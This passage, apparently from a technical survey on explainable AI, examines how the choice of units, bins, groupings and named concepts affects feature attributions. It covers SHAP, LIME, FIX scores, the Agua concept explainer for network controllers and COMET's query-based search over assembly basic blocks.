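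With the first table, the late-payment columns get 0 and 1/2, and income gets 1/2. With the second, both late-payment columns contain 40 and each is sufficient alone, so all three columns get 1/3. The late payments therefore get a total of 1/2 with the first table and 2/3 with the second. Part of the problem is that scoring the columns separately requires running the model on an applicant with 40 very late payments but no late payments in total. If the analyst treats the two columns as one group, the late payments get 1/2 in both tables. The paper proves that grouped Shapley values stay the same under any reversible re-encoding within a group.

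Categorical columns raise the same problem. Analysts often use one-hot encoding, which turns a column such as "occupation" into a separate yes-or-no column for each occupation. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) shows that treating these yes-or-no columns as one unit gives the Shapley value of the original column, while adding up their separate values generally doesn't.

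Binning loses information, so it can have larger effects. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how it affects SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's widely used method for estimating Shapley values. They trained a classifier to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature. When they divided ages into 12 equal ranges, replaced each age with the median of its range, and ran SHAP again on the same model, age fell to fifth place.

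They also report shifts of up to 20 places, but in those experiments they retrained the model on the binned data. The new model may have relied less on age, in which case SHAP could have ranked age correctly for both models. The dataset has eight features, so age could move 20 places only because the ranking counts one-hot columns separately.

Hwang and colleagues then kept the model fixed and searched for age ranges that made age look as unimportant as possible. Even so, the scores added up to the model's original decision for at least 88% of people. A lender could use such a search to hide a model's reliance on age from an auditor. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. The researchers measured this importance by adding up the scores of race's one-hot columns. That sum depends on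 the encoding, so some of the drop may come from having fewer columns.

SHAP and LIME both sample at random, so their scores vary slightly between runs. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this variation before testing the effect of binning. He trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict income from census data and kept it fixed. He then explained its predictions for the same 120 people, once with their exact ages and once with each age replaced by the midpoint of a bin. The noise floor is the change in age's score when the explainer runs again with only the random numbers changed. The table gives the median change from binning as a multiple of that floor.

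| Bins for age | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Binning changed SHAP's scores by more than the noise in every case, but changed LIME's by more than the noise only with three bins. A figure below 1 means that someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs couldn't tell the effect of binning from chance. It doesn't mean that binning had no effect on LIME, because the exact and binned runs shared their random numbers while the noise runs did not.

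The rankings hardly changed, and the typical person had the same three most important features with exact and binned ages. Hwang's large shifts therefore don't show what typically happens, although Patel's evidence comes from one dataset, one feature and one type of model. The predictions were also stable, with at most 5.8% of people moving to the other income class. But depending on the bins, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class while SHAP's score for age changed by more than noise would usually explain. Checking that a model's predictions are stable when the data changes therefore doesn't show that its explanations are stable too.

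Patel also proves that freezing the model doesn't isolate the explainer's effect. With three equal-width bins, everyone younger than 41.3 is treated as 29.2 years old. Running SHAP with these bins gives exactly the same result as explaining the original model's prediction for a person of the rounded age, compared with other people whose ages are also rounded. The new score may therefore be correct for that comparison rather than for the one with exact ages. LIME has no such equivalence, and its standard software also sorts continuous features into quartiles by default.

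### Where units come from

The simplest approach is to use the units that people in the field already use. Surgeons talk about organs, database administrators about the steps of a query, and compiler engineers about instructions and dependencies. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning, such as everything about a house's location in a model of house prices, or by strong correlation. They recommend trying several groupings for the same prediction, because no standard grouping exists.

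*Improving Explanations* (2026) selects a model's features before training, partly by a score for how easy they are to understand. On two datasets, this produced more understandable features with a small loss of accuracy, but the researchers have not yet tested the explanations with users.

For images, the usual units are square patches or segments of similar neighbouring pixels. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), single pixels are poor units because removing one rarely changes the prediction much, and having fewer units reduces the computation. Sensor readings can be divided into equal slices of time for the same reasons.

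Syntax is another way to divide text and code. COMET, for example, uses the instruction, a syntactic group of tokens, as a unit. Syntactic units are easy to compute and familiar to programmers, but tokens that interact in the model can fall in different units. In COMET's first example, the dependency between the `add` and `mov` instructions belongs to neither one. COMET therefore lists dependencies separately, but only between pairs of instructions, so it has to describe a chain of three instructions as two dependencies.

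Software can also find groups by analyzing the model. *Shapley Sets* (2023) merges inputs that interact. In the first formula, it would join x₁ and x₂ and leave x₃ and x₄ separate. For n inputs, its running time grows in proportion to n log n, much more slowly than the time needed to compute the exact Shapley formula.

Sum-of-Parts learns its groups during training. For each image, one network selects up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image's patches. The original model makes a prediction from each group, and another network assigns weights to those predictions. The final prediction is the weighted sum, so the explanation matches the calculation exactly. In a test on labelled photographs, the average overlap between the groups and the labelled objects was 0.63, compared with 0.51 for the next best method.

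But this approach creates a new model and explains that model instead of the original. On the same photographs, the new model's error rate was 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the original. Training the new model also requires access to the original's internal layers, so engineers who can only send queries can't use this approach.

Learned groups can leak the answer too. If a network chooses one shape of group for dogs and another for cats, the choice of group already determines the prediction, and the weights explain little. To check for this, You and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from the outlines of the groups alone. It did no better than chance on the Sum-of-Parts groups, but reached 13.4% accuracy on groups from one of the other methods, where chance was 0.1%.

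### Agreement with experts

Experts can also judge whether the units make sense to them. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, turned this into a score between 0 and 1, using six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine. The calculation has three steps:

1. Give each proposed group an agreement score. If experts have marked regions in the input, this is the group's overlap with the best-matching region: the number of inputs they share, divided by the number that belong to either. Otherwise, experts supply a formula.
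2. Give each input, such as a pixel or word, the average score of the groups that contain it, or 0 if none does.
3. Average over all inputs.

Suppose experts divide four inputs into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and a method proposes {1, 2} and {3}. The first proposed group scores 1 and the second scores 1/2. Inputs 1 to 4 therefore get 1, 1, 1/2 and 0, and the FIX score is their average, 0.625. Putting each input in its own group would score 0.5, and so would putting all four in one group, so groups that are too fine can score the same as groups that are too coarse.

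These are some of the results for medical images:

| Units | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Square patches | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Segments of similar pixels (Quickshift) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Segments from a large image model (SAM) | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Segments agreed with the experts far better than square patches did, so patches are a poor choice for explaining a prediction to a surgeon. The whole image scored highest of all on surgery, but it is useless as an explanation because it doesn't single out any part of the image. Its overlap with a marked region is the region's share of the image, so its score of 0.46 means that the largest marked region covered nearly half of the average image.

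For text, Jin and colleagues compared words, phrases and sentences, taking a phrase to be the text between two punctuation marks:

| Units | Politeness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Phrases | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Sentences | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Random groups of words | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Phrases did worse than random groups on both tasks, which suggests that punctuation is a poor guide to meaningful units. The success of words is less informative, at least for politeness, because splitting a phrase into words can never lower the politeness score. The formula compares a group with categories from an expert word list, such as apologies, and uses the category with the highest average similarity, so a single word always gets its own best category. Scores can't be compared between datasets, because each dataset defines agreement differently.

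These scores measure whether units are intuitive, not whether the model relies on them.

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to explanations that language models write in prose, using claims as the units. A language model acting as judge splits the explanation into separate claims, merges repetitions, and rejects claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the answer. It then compares the remaining claims with a list of expert criteria, such as "advanced age increases susceptibility to sepsis". Each claim scores 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match, and 0 if it matches nothing or was rejected. The final score is the average over all claims, so an explanation with one complete match, one partial match and two rejected claims would score 0.375.

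Experts had less influence on the criteria than the design suggests. A language model drafted the lists from the research literature, and the experts left about 90% of the items unchanged.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models, which they accessed in January 2026, on seven tasks. Scores for classifying emotions ranged from 0.66 to 0.92, and scores for predicting sepsis from 0.30 to 0.56. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. The scores also didn't consistently rise with accuracy, so a model could give the right answer with reasons that a specialist would consider irrelevant. Like the FIX score, the T-FIX score can't show what the model relied on.

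### A procedure for choosing

An engineer can combine these findings into a short procedure that needs only query access. The results also depend on how the engineer removes a feature.

1. Start from the decision. Someone who will edit the code needs units they can edit, such as instructions. Someone who wants to know what kind of block a model gets wrong may need only counts and types of instruction.
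2. List the parts that the intended reader already uses, and keep columns together if they encode the same quantity.
3. Test pairs of units for interaction. With the rest of the input in place, add the prediction with both units to the prediction with neither, then subtract the two predictions with only one. The result is 1 for x₁ and x₂ in the first formula and 0 for x₃ and x₄. For the invented figures used earlier for the dependency and the `pop`, it is 1.3 + 0.7 − 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.2 cycles. Merge a pair, or list it as an extra feature, only if the interaction is large enough to affect the decision. At COMET's tolerance of half a cycle, these two can stay separate.
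4. Remove the members of each group one at a time, including groups with scores near zero. For {x₃, x₄}, this reveals the effects of 1 and −1.
5. Run the explainer several times without changing anything, then try another reasonable grouping or set of bins. Rely only on conclusions that hold under both and are larger than the variation between runs.
6. Record the units and bins with the explanation, so that nobody later compares scores from different representations.

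Testing every pair of features is practical for a basic block, since 20 instructions have 190 pairs. It would take too long for an image with thousands of pixels, so the engineer has to start with segments and split only those that matter.

Certain results suggest that the units are wrong:

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature changes the prediction much more than its score suggests | The scores split an interaction | Merge the features that interact |
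| A group scores near zero, but removing its members one by one has large effects | Effects cancel within the group | Split the group |
| A group's score differs from the sum of its members' scores | An interaction crosses the group's boundary, or the groups are correlated | Try a different boundary and report both results |
| Removing any single unit has almost no effect | The units are too small, or others carry the same information | Use larger units or group correlated ones |
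| Two models that behave differently get the same explanation on most inputs | The units are too coarse to separate them | Add more specific features |
| New bins change a score by more than repeated runs do | The explanation depends on the representation | Use the exact values if the model takes them |

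## Using named concepts in place of raw inputs

A concept is a named condition, such as "the connection is getting worse", that may depend on many raw inputs at several moments. The person who runs a video service thinks in these terms, but the model that sets the video quality receives dozens of separate measurements. Concepts are coarse in both senses, because one concept can cover much of the input and fit many different inputs. They are the easiest units to read, but the model's input doesn't contain them, so an explanation that uses concepts needs a way to decide when each one is present.

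### A decision tree with 195 nodes

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk at several quality levels, and a controller chooses the level of the next chunk. If the level is too high, the viewer's buffer (the video already downloaded) runs out and playback stops. Gelato is a neural network that makes this choice for Puffer, a platform for live television. Its inputs include the size, quality and sending time of recent chunks, the state of the buffer, and the sizes and qualities of the next few chunks.

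*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, which trains a decision tree to imitate a learned model in order to expose the model's shortcuts and spurious correlations. Each decision node compares an input with a threshold. *Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied Trustee to Gelato and got a tree with 195 decision nodes, or 61 after pruning. In one case, Gelato had chosen low quality for a viewer whose buffer was recovering. The pruned tree's explanation was a path through seven nodes, with conditions such as "buffer one step ago at most 0.91" and "chunk size one step ago at most 0.05". An engineer can check each condition but still has to work out what they mean together.

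Agua, the method Patel and colleagues propose instead, attributes the same choice mainly to "extreme network degradation". The measurements fit this description, since the time needed to send a two-second chunk had risen from one second to three and then fallen back only to two.

### How Agua builds an explanation

Agua trains a surrogate that first converts the controller's input into concepts and then converts the concepts into an output. Training takes five steps:

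1. **Draw up the concepts.** A language model reads a survey of the field and lists the key concepts behind each possible output. Software removes concepts whose descriptions are too similar, and an engineer edits the rest. Patel and colleagues ended up with 16 concepts for video streaming, 8 for congestion control (deciding how fast to send data over a shared network) and 10 for detecting denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic.
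2. **Describe inputs in words.** The language model gets the numbers for one input and fills in a template about how each quantity starts, changes and ends. It described a buffer that stayed at about 15 seconds as a sign of "robust buffer capacity".
3. **Score the similarity.** A text embedding model turns each description and each concept into a list of numbers. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how close they are in meaning. Agua sorts the scores into low (up to 0.2), medium (up to 0.6) and high.
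4. **Train the concept map.** A small neural network learns to predict these levels from the controller's internal representation, the list of numbers that the controller computes from its input on the way to a decision. The controller itself stays unchanged.
5. **Train the output map.** A linear model learns to reproduce the controller's output from the predicted levels.

The finished surrogate is

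f′(x) = Wᵀ δ(h(x)) + b

where h(x) is the controller's representation of input x, δ is the concept map, W holds the weights and b the constants. Multiplying each level's value by its weight gives its contribution to an output. Because "low" is a level of its own, the absence of a concept can also be a reason. One of the main things that would have favoured medium quality in the example was the absence of "high network throughput". The language model has no role once training is over.

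Before showing the contributions, Agua rescales them with a softmax function, which makes them all positive, so that they add up to the probability of the chosen output. This keeps their order but hides whether each concept favoured or opposed the output. Contributions of 2, 0 and −2, for example, would become shares of about 87%, 12% and 2%, so a concept that opposed the output would look like a weak reason for it. In the video example, "recent network improvement" has a small share in the choice of low quality, and an engineer can't tell from that share whether the improvement favoured the choice, opposed it or made no difference.

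Step 4 requires access to the controller's internal representation, so Agua, unlike COMET, is not a query-only method. It also can't yet explain models that have no such representation, such as ensembles of decision trees. *ConceptDistil*, by Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022), explains any black-box classifier in terms of concepts by training another model to imitate it. Agua could also work from queries alone if its concept map started from the raw inputs, but the map could then use information that the controller doesn't use.

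### Fidelity in three applications

Patel and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of unseen inputs for which the surrogate and the controller give the same output.

| Application | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned | Agua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming (Gelato) | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.983 |
| Congestion control (Aurora) | 0.215 | 0.235 | 0.936 |
| Attack detection (LUCID) | 0.991 | 0.977 | 1.000 |

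These Agua figures are for a version that used GPT-4o. With the open model Llama 3.3, they were at most 0.004 lower. The gap between Trustee and Agua is very large for congestion control and small elsewhere. On attack detection, the difference between the full tree and Agua amounts to four of the 450 test inputs.

Patel and colleagues attribute the gap to features, arguing that a faithful explanation in terms of raw inputs needs too many of them. But Agua's surrogate also has the advantage of starting from the controller's own representation, where the controller has already done much of the processing, while Trustee's tree starts from raw inputs. The paper doesn't include a tree trained on the representation or a version of Agua trained on raw inputs, either of which would show how much the concepts contribute.

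Fidelity also depends on the number of concepts. With very few, Agua did hardly better than an explainer that always gives the controller's most common output. As Patel and colleagues added concepts, fidelity rose and then levelled off. Low fidelity is therefore a warning that the list of concepts is too short. The rise is weaker evidence that the added concepts are the right ones, because each added concept, whatever its name, gives the linear model three more numbers to fit.

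The names depend on the language model's descriptions. Patel and colleagues checked these by filling in the template by hand for 16 video inputs. The handwritten and generated descriptions agreed on a little over 72% of the five strongest concepts, so typically at least one of the five differed. The paper doesn't report how accurately the concept map predicts the levels for new inputs. If the map predicts "volatile network conditions" badly, the number with that label in the surrogate represents something else, and the surrogate's fidelity could still be high.

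Some concept names are also vague enough to fit almost anything. Agua attributes LUCID's detection of one type of attack largely to "payload anomalies" and "protocol anomalies". In this attack, the sender repeatedly requests connections without completing them, and the requests normally carry no payload. An engineer could take the missing payload as the anomaly, but would probably have accepted "high request rates" as an explanation just as readily.

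### Repairing Aurora

Aurora, a congestion controller, kept raising and lowering its sending rate although the network seemed stable. The adjustments were milliseconds apart, too close together for an engineer to study one by one, so Patel and colleagues averaged Agua's explanations over longer intervals. The sharp cuts coincided with "rapidly increasing latency" (the delay before data arrives), and the recoveries with "decreasing packet loss". They concluded that Aurora's inputs gave too little context to represent latency accurately. They added average latency to the inputs, lengthened the history from 10 steps to 15, lowered the learning rate, and encouraged more exploration in training. The retrained controller held a steady rate close to the link's capacity.

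The repair worked, but that doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because four things changed at once. A longer history or gentler training might have steadied the controller even if latency wasn't part of the problem. Aurora's assessment of latency may also have been accurate, since a sender that exceeds the link's capacity creates a queue, which increases latency. In that case Aurora was reacting correctly to a delay it had caused, and the problem was how far it overshot. The latency logs would distinguish these cases.

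Concepts can be useful even if they aren't the controller's reasons for its decisions. Patel and colleagues used them to label Puffer's network traces from 2021 and 2024, and found that volatile throughput and rapidly emptying buffers had become more common. They then retrained Gelato only on the kinds of trace that the old data lacked. This version reached a higher average quality of experience than a copy retrained on all the new data, and the copy had not caught up after more than 10 million training steps. For this result, the labels only need to sort the traces sensibly. The paper doesn't compare them with a simpler way of choosing traces, such as taking the slowest connections.

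MIT reports that CW-Net, which explains a self-driving planner with phrases such as "close to cyclist", helped safety drivers predict a vehicle's behaviour more accurately in tests on a private track. *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of the Agua paper, notes that fidelity doesn't measure this kind of practical value.

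### How much of the representation the concepts cover

Agua's fidelity shows that its concepts are enough to reproduce most of a controller's decisions. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* (2026), object that a list of concepts can pass this test and still leave out most of what the model has learned. They treat each concept as a direction in the space of the model's representations and calculate

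completeness = variance along the concept directions / total variance.

For Agua's own lists of concepts, the result was 13.33% for video streaming, 8.65% for congestion control and 12.67% for attack detection.

These figures are better than they sound, because eight random directions in a 3,096-dimensional representation would cover only 8/3,096 of the variance on average, or 0.26%. The eight concepts for congestion control cover about 33 times as much. However, Niedermayer and colleagues may have analysed text embeddings instead of the controllers' own representations, since they report the same 3,096 dimensions for three quite different controllers and refer to embeddings generated by language models.

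The paper also reports a more generous score, which ignores the directions in which the representations vary least. The score is the largest share of the variance that can be kept while the concepts still cover essentially all of the variance kept. For congestion control it was about 76%. For video streaming and attack detection, the text gives 57.74% and 62.89%, but the figure gives 63.65% and 57.95%.

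The more generous score is a poor test of the concepts. Almost any eight directions can describe every point in an eight-dimensional space, just as two arrows on a flat sheet can describe every point on it unless they lie along the same line. Once the analysis has reduced the representation to its eight main directions, eight concepts will cover all of it, whatever they mean, and eight random directions would score about the same. The 76% therefore reflects how concentrated the representation is, and provides very little information about latency or packet loss.

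Even the stricter score doesn't show which concepts determine the model's decisions. Suppose a controller represents each input by two independent numbers, one with a variance of 9 and the other with a variance of 1, and lowers the video quality whenever the less variable number is negative. A concept that matches the more variable number covers 90% of the variance but explains none of the decisions, while one that matches the less variable number covers 10% and explains them all. Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss features that vary little but are critical to decisions.

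High fidelity doesn't show that a surrogate relies on the same concepts as the model, because one concept can stand in for another that is correlated with it, as race could for criminal history in Rudin's example. If latency and packet loss always rise together in the test data, a surrogate that puts all its weight on "increasing packet loss" will match every decision of a controller that reacts only to latency. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that when several routes lead to the same prediction, an explanation made after the fact may not reflect the model's actual reasoning.

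### Warnings from image models

Researchers have examined concept explanations of image classifiers more thoroughly. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja studied methods that automatically find concepts as directions in a classifier's representation. They first checked whether existing faithfulness tests were reliable. The weights of a classifier's last layer explain that layer perfectly, so they compared this explanation's scores with those of random concepts. One established test trains a small neural network to rebuild the representation from the concepts. The rebuilt representation produced the classifier's original top class for 97.6% of images when the concepts and their importances were random, but for only 9% with the perfect explanation. The test's network had about a million parameters, enough to compensate for meaningless concepts.

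Kumar and Ahuja's replacement, SURF, needs no training. It adds up the concepts, weighted by the importances that the explanation gives, and compares the totals with the classifier's output for every class. None of the seven methods they tested was faithful by this standard. A method called ICE agreed with the classifier's top class for 98.9% of images but put 63% of the probability on the wrong classes. The best method, which uses sparse autoencoders, agreed for 99.2% of images and misplaced 19.5% of the probability. Adding concepts often didn't help and made some methods worse.

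These methods differ from Agua, which starts from named concepts and uses one list for all outputs. But Agua's fidelity, like the 98.9%, measures only how often the top output matches. Its answers to questions such as "why not medium quality?" depend on the weights for outputs that the controller rejected, which fidelity hardly tests. Agua also needs a check with meaningless concepts. An engineer could replace the eight concepts for congestion control with eight random directions in the text-embedding space, sort the similarities into three levels as before, and retrain both maps. If fidelity stayed near 0.94, then high fidelity would not be evidence for the named concepts.

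In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) question a more basic assumption. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" assumes that the model recognises the toilet and infers the bathroom from it. They therefore trained simple classifiers on the features of an image network to measure how well the classifiers could learn each concept. They scored them with a version of average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images that contain the concept above those that don't. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in a widely used dataset, against 37.5% for the scenes that such concepts explain. For bird species, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, more than any of the five concepts in its explanation: toilet (39.9%), shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door (9.6%).

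Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. That is sensible, but a model can still rely on a hard concept, because several unreliable cues can combine into a reliable prediction. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. The finding is most damaging to explanations that rest on one or two hard concepts. For Agua, the relevant figure is again the accuracy of the concept map.

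An explanation also depends on the examples used to build it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two sets of labelled images. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one set, but plaything and road with the other. The researchers recommend examples that resemble the model's training data. Network conditions on Puffer changed between 2021 and 2024, so Agua surrogates built from the two periods' traces may produce different explanations, even if Gelato itself is the same.

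The study also found that people struggle with long lists and mostly prefer no more than 32 concepts, a limit that Agua's lists respect.

### Erasing concepts to test them

All these explanations rest on correlations between concepts and outputs. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) instead erases concepts from an image's representation and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. The method looks for sets of concepts that are sufficient for the prediction (abductive explanations) or necessary for it (contrastive explanations), and that are minimal, meaning no concept can be left out. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient.

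Fully checking that two concepts out of 300 are sufficient would be impossible, because the search would have to try every combination of the other 298. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original, which reduces the check to a single run of the classifier's final part. They report evidence for this assumption in their models, but it would be risky for a network controller, where some concepts count against the decision. If "high throughput" counts against a prediction of low video quality, restoring it could reverse that prediction when the other concepts only narrowly support it.

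The search also returns far too many explanations. For correctly classified cars, it found an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per image with one method of erasing concepts, 167 with a second, and 56 with a third. Canizales and colleagues address this by counting which explanations recur across many images, and they report that a few short ones cover most of a group. But the result still depends heavily on the erasure method, even with the same model and images.

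One problem is that erasing a concept can disturb other things. One of the three methods first rebuilds the representation from a small number of concepts. With the VGG19 classifiers, this step often changed the prediction before the researchers had erased anything, so they dropped the method for those models. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether for similar reasons. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may remove parts of other concepts, and may produce a representation unlike any that occurs in normal use, for which the model's output means little.

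For a controller such as Aurora, an engineer can edit the inputs instead of the representation. The engineer replaces the rising latency recorded just before a sharp rate cut with flat latency, then runs Aurora again. If Aurora still cuts its rate, "rapidly increasing latency" was not necessary for that decision. This test requires only the ability to query the controller. However, the edited inputs must be realistic, and flat latency alongside heavy packet loss may never have occurred in training.

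## Finding the explanation by querying the model

COMET tests basic blocks much as an engineer can test Aurora by hand. It edits the input, runs the model again and checks whether the output has changed. An engineer who suspects a cause may need only a few edits, but COMET starts without a hypothesis, so it has to make edits automatically and decide which features to test next. Chaudhary and colleagues designed their own method for making the edits and adapted the search method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed in *Anchors* for classifiers of text, images and tables.

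### Changing a block without breaking it

COMET first turns the block into a graph. Each instruction becomes a node labelled with its position, and each dependency becomes an arrow from the earlier instruction to the later one. Each arrow is labelled with its dependency type (read-after-write, write-after-read or write-after-write), and two instructions can have several arrows between them. The candidate features are the nodes, the arrows and the number of nodes.

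COMET then makes changed copies of the block with three kinds of edit:

- **Replacing an operation.** The new operation must accept the same operands. In `add rcx, rax`, COMET can replace `add` with `sub` or `mov`, but not with `pop`, which takes only one operand. It never introduces jumps or calls.
- **Deleting an instruction.** The arrows to and from that instruction disappear too.
- **Changing an operand.** COMET breaks a dependency by swapping a register, memory address or constant for another of the same type and size.

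When the search isn't holding an instruction fixed, COMET leaves its operation alone half the time. The other half of the time, it deletes the instruction with probability 0.33 and replaces the operation with probability 0.67. (The paper's main text describes deletion and replacement as equally likely, but the appendix gives a deletion probability of 0.33 for all the experiments.) Dependencies also remain about half the time, though the exact rate varies by block. Chaudhary and colleagues chose these settings by trying several values on 100 blocks with a simple cost model whose predictions they already knew how to explain. The settings therefore suit that model and may not be the best for Ithemal.

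Some explanation tools for text and code use a language model to fill in the changed parts. Chaudhary and colleagues avoided this because it can produce invalid code. But many of COMET's copies, though valid, are blocks that no compiler would produce, and Ithemal was trained on blocks from real programs. If Ithemal's prediction changes sharply on such a copy, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the missing feature.

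Chaudhary and colleagues estimate that 6.58 × 10²⁹ of the 1.94 × 10³⁸ possible copies of the seven-instruction block mentioned earlier leave the first instruction unchanged. If COMET drew evenly from all the copies, the coverage of that instruction would be about three in a billion, but with COMET's actual settings it is about 0.5. The researchers wanted even sampling but found it too hard, so they used a sampler that produces varied copies. Engineers can therefore use coverage to rank explanations from the same sampler, but it doesn't measure the share of all possible blocks that an explanation fits.

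### Deciding how many copies to test

COMET estimates each feature set's precision from a sample of changed copies. Testing the same number of copies for every set would spend too many queries on sets with clearly low precision and too few on sets with similar precision, which are harder to rank.

Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate set is a machine, and each query is one play, which returns 1 if the prediction stays close and 0 otherwise. They use KL-LUCB, an algorithm that Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan published in 2013, which keeps a confidence interval for the precision of every candidate. In each round, it tests one more copy for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and one more for whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit. It stops when the first candidate's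 lower limit comes within a set tolerance of the second's upper limit, or exceeds it.

Suppose that a share p of n copies stayed close. The interval then contains every value q for which

n × [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ c.

A simple choice for c is ln 20, or about 3, which gives each limit at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The real algorithm uses a larger value because it compares several candidates and checks the results repeatedly. With c = ln 20, 19 successes in 20 copies give a lower limit of 0.74, which passes COMET's threshold of 0.7. Fourteen successes in 20 give an interval from 0.43 to 0.90, which doesn't show whether the precision is above the threshold. A set with a true precision of 0.72 would need about 3,100 copies before its lower limit passed 0.7. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a wider tolerance or a cap on the number of samples for such cases.

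COMET uses a threshold of 0.7, much lower than the 0.95 used in *Anchors*. Chaudhary and colleagues chose 0.7 because it was the highest threshold that kept COMET's accuracy on the simple cost model at its maximum.

COMET estimates coverage without querying the model, because it only has to check whether the features remain in each changed copy. It uses 10,000 copies per estimate. Coverage can be harder to obtain for text. *A Sea of Words* (2022) points out that the standard Anchors software looks for the shortest set that passes the precision test, since short sets tend to have high coverage.

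### Growing the feature set

A block with 10 instructions and 15 dependencies has 26 candidate features and about 67 million possible sets of them. COMET uses beam search, which examines a small part of this space:

1. Start with the empty set and make every set that has one feature.
2. Estimate the precision of each set and keep the best ten.
3. Among the sets whose precision is confidently above the threshold, remember the one with the highest coverage.
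4. Add one more feature to each of the ten in every possible way. Drop any new set whose coverage is no higher than that of the best passing set so far, because adding features can't raise coverage.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates remain, and return the remembered set.

The search examines at most 260 sets per round for this block. It always ends because the set of all features leaves nothing to change, so it must pass.

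Ribeiro and colleagues started with a greedy search, which keeps only one set of features per round. It can't undo a bad early choice, and it ignores coverage. Beam search, which keeps several sets, reduces both problems. But it can still miss a useful pair of features if neither raises precision much by itself, because it may drop both before trying them together.

Predictions close to a decision boundary are also difficult to explain. In one example in *Anchors*, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and almost any change to his data reversed the prediction. The explanation needed nine conditions, including his age range, occupation and country. It was accurate, but a reader could learn little from it except that the case was borderline.

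COMET takes about a minute per explanation on a 20-core desktop processor. Abel and Reineke measured 8 milliseconds per block for Ithemal, so a minute allows about 7,500 sequential queries at that speed. *MAnchors* (2025) proposes speeding up this kind of search by reusing rules from earlier explanations.

### A worked search

A block has four instructions that cost 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 0.5 cycles. The last instruction reads the result of the third. The example uses these assumptions:

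- The model predicts the largest of the number of instructions divided by four, the cost of each instruction, and the cost of each read-after-write dependency. A dependency costs as much as its two instructions together, which is 1.5 here.
- A prediction is close if it is within 0.25 cycles of the original.
- Each instruction that the search may change keeps its operation with probability 0.5, disappears with probability 0.165 and gets a new operation with probability 0.335. If the search holds the number of instructions fixed, deletion is impossible and the chance of a new operation rises to 0.5.
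- A new operation costs the same as the old one 19 times out of 20. Otherwise it costs 4 cycles.
- A changed register breaks the dependency half the time, unless the search is holding the dependency fixed. Deleting either instruction also removes the dependency, but a new operation leaves it in place.
- If the search holds the dependency fixed, both of its instructions keep their operations.
- All changes are independent, and no new dependencies appear.
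- Coverage counts the dependency as present whenever the link survives, even if the operations at its ends have changed.

The original prediction is max(4/4, 1, 1.5) = 1.5, so any prediction from 1.25 to 1.75 is close. Without the dependency, the prediction falls to 1 or less unless a slow operation raises it to 4. A copy's prediction is therefore close only if the copy keeps the dependency and has no slow operation.

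If the search holds only the number of instructions fixed, the dependency remains half the time. Each instruction has a 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 chance of becoming slow, so precision is 0.5 × 0.975⁴ = 0.45. If the search holds only the dependency fixed, the prediction can change only if instruction 1 or 2 becomes slow, so precision is (1 − 0.335 × 0.05)² = 0.97.

| Features held fixed | Precision | Coverage |
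|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Instruction 1 or instruction 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Instruction 3 or instruction 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Number of instructions | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Dependency | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Instructions 3 and 4 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Number of instructions and dependency | 0.95 | 0.24 |

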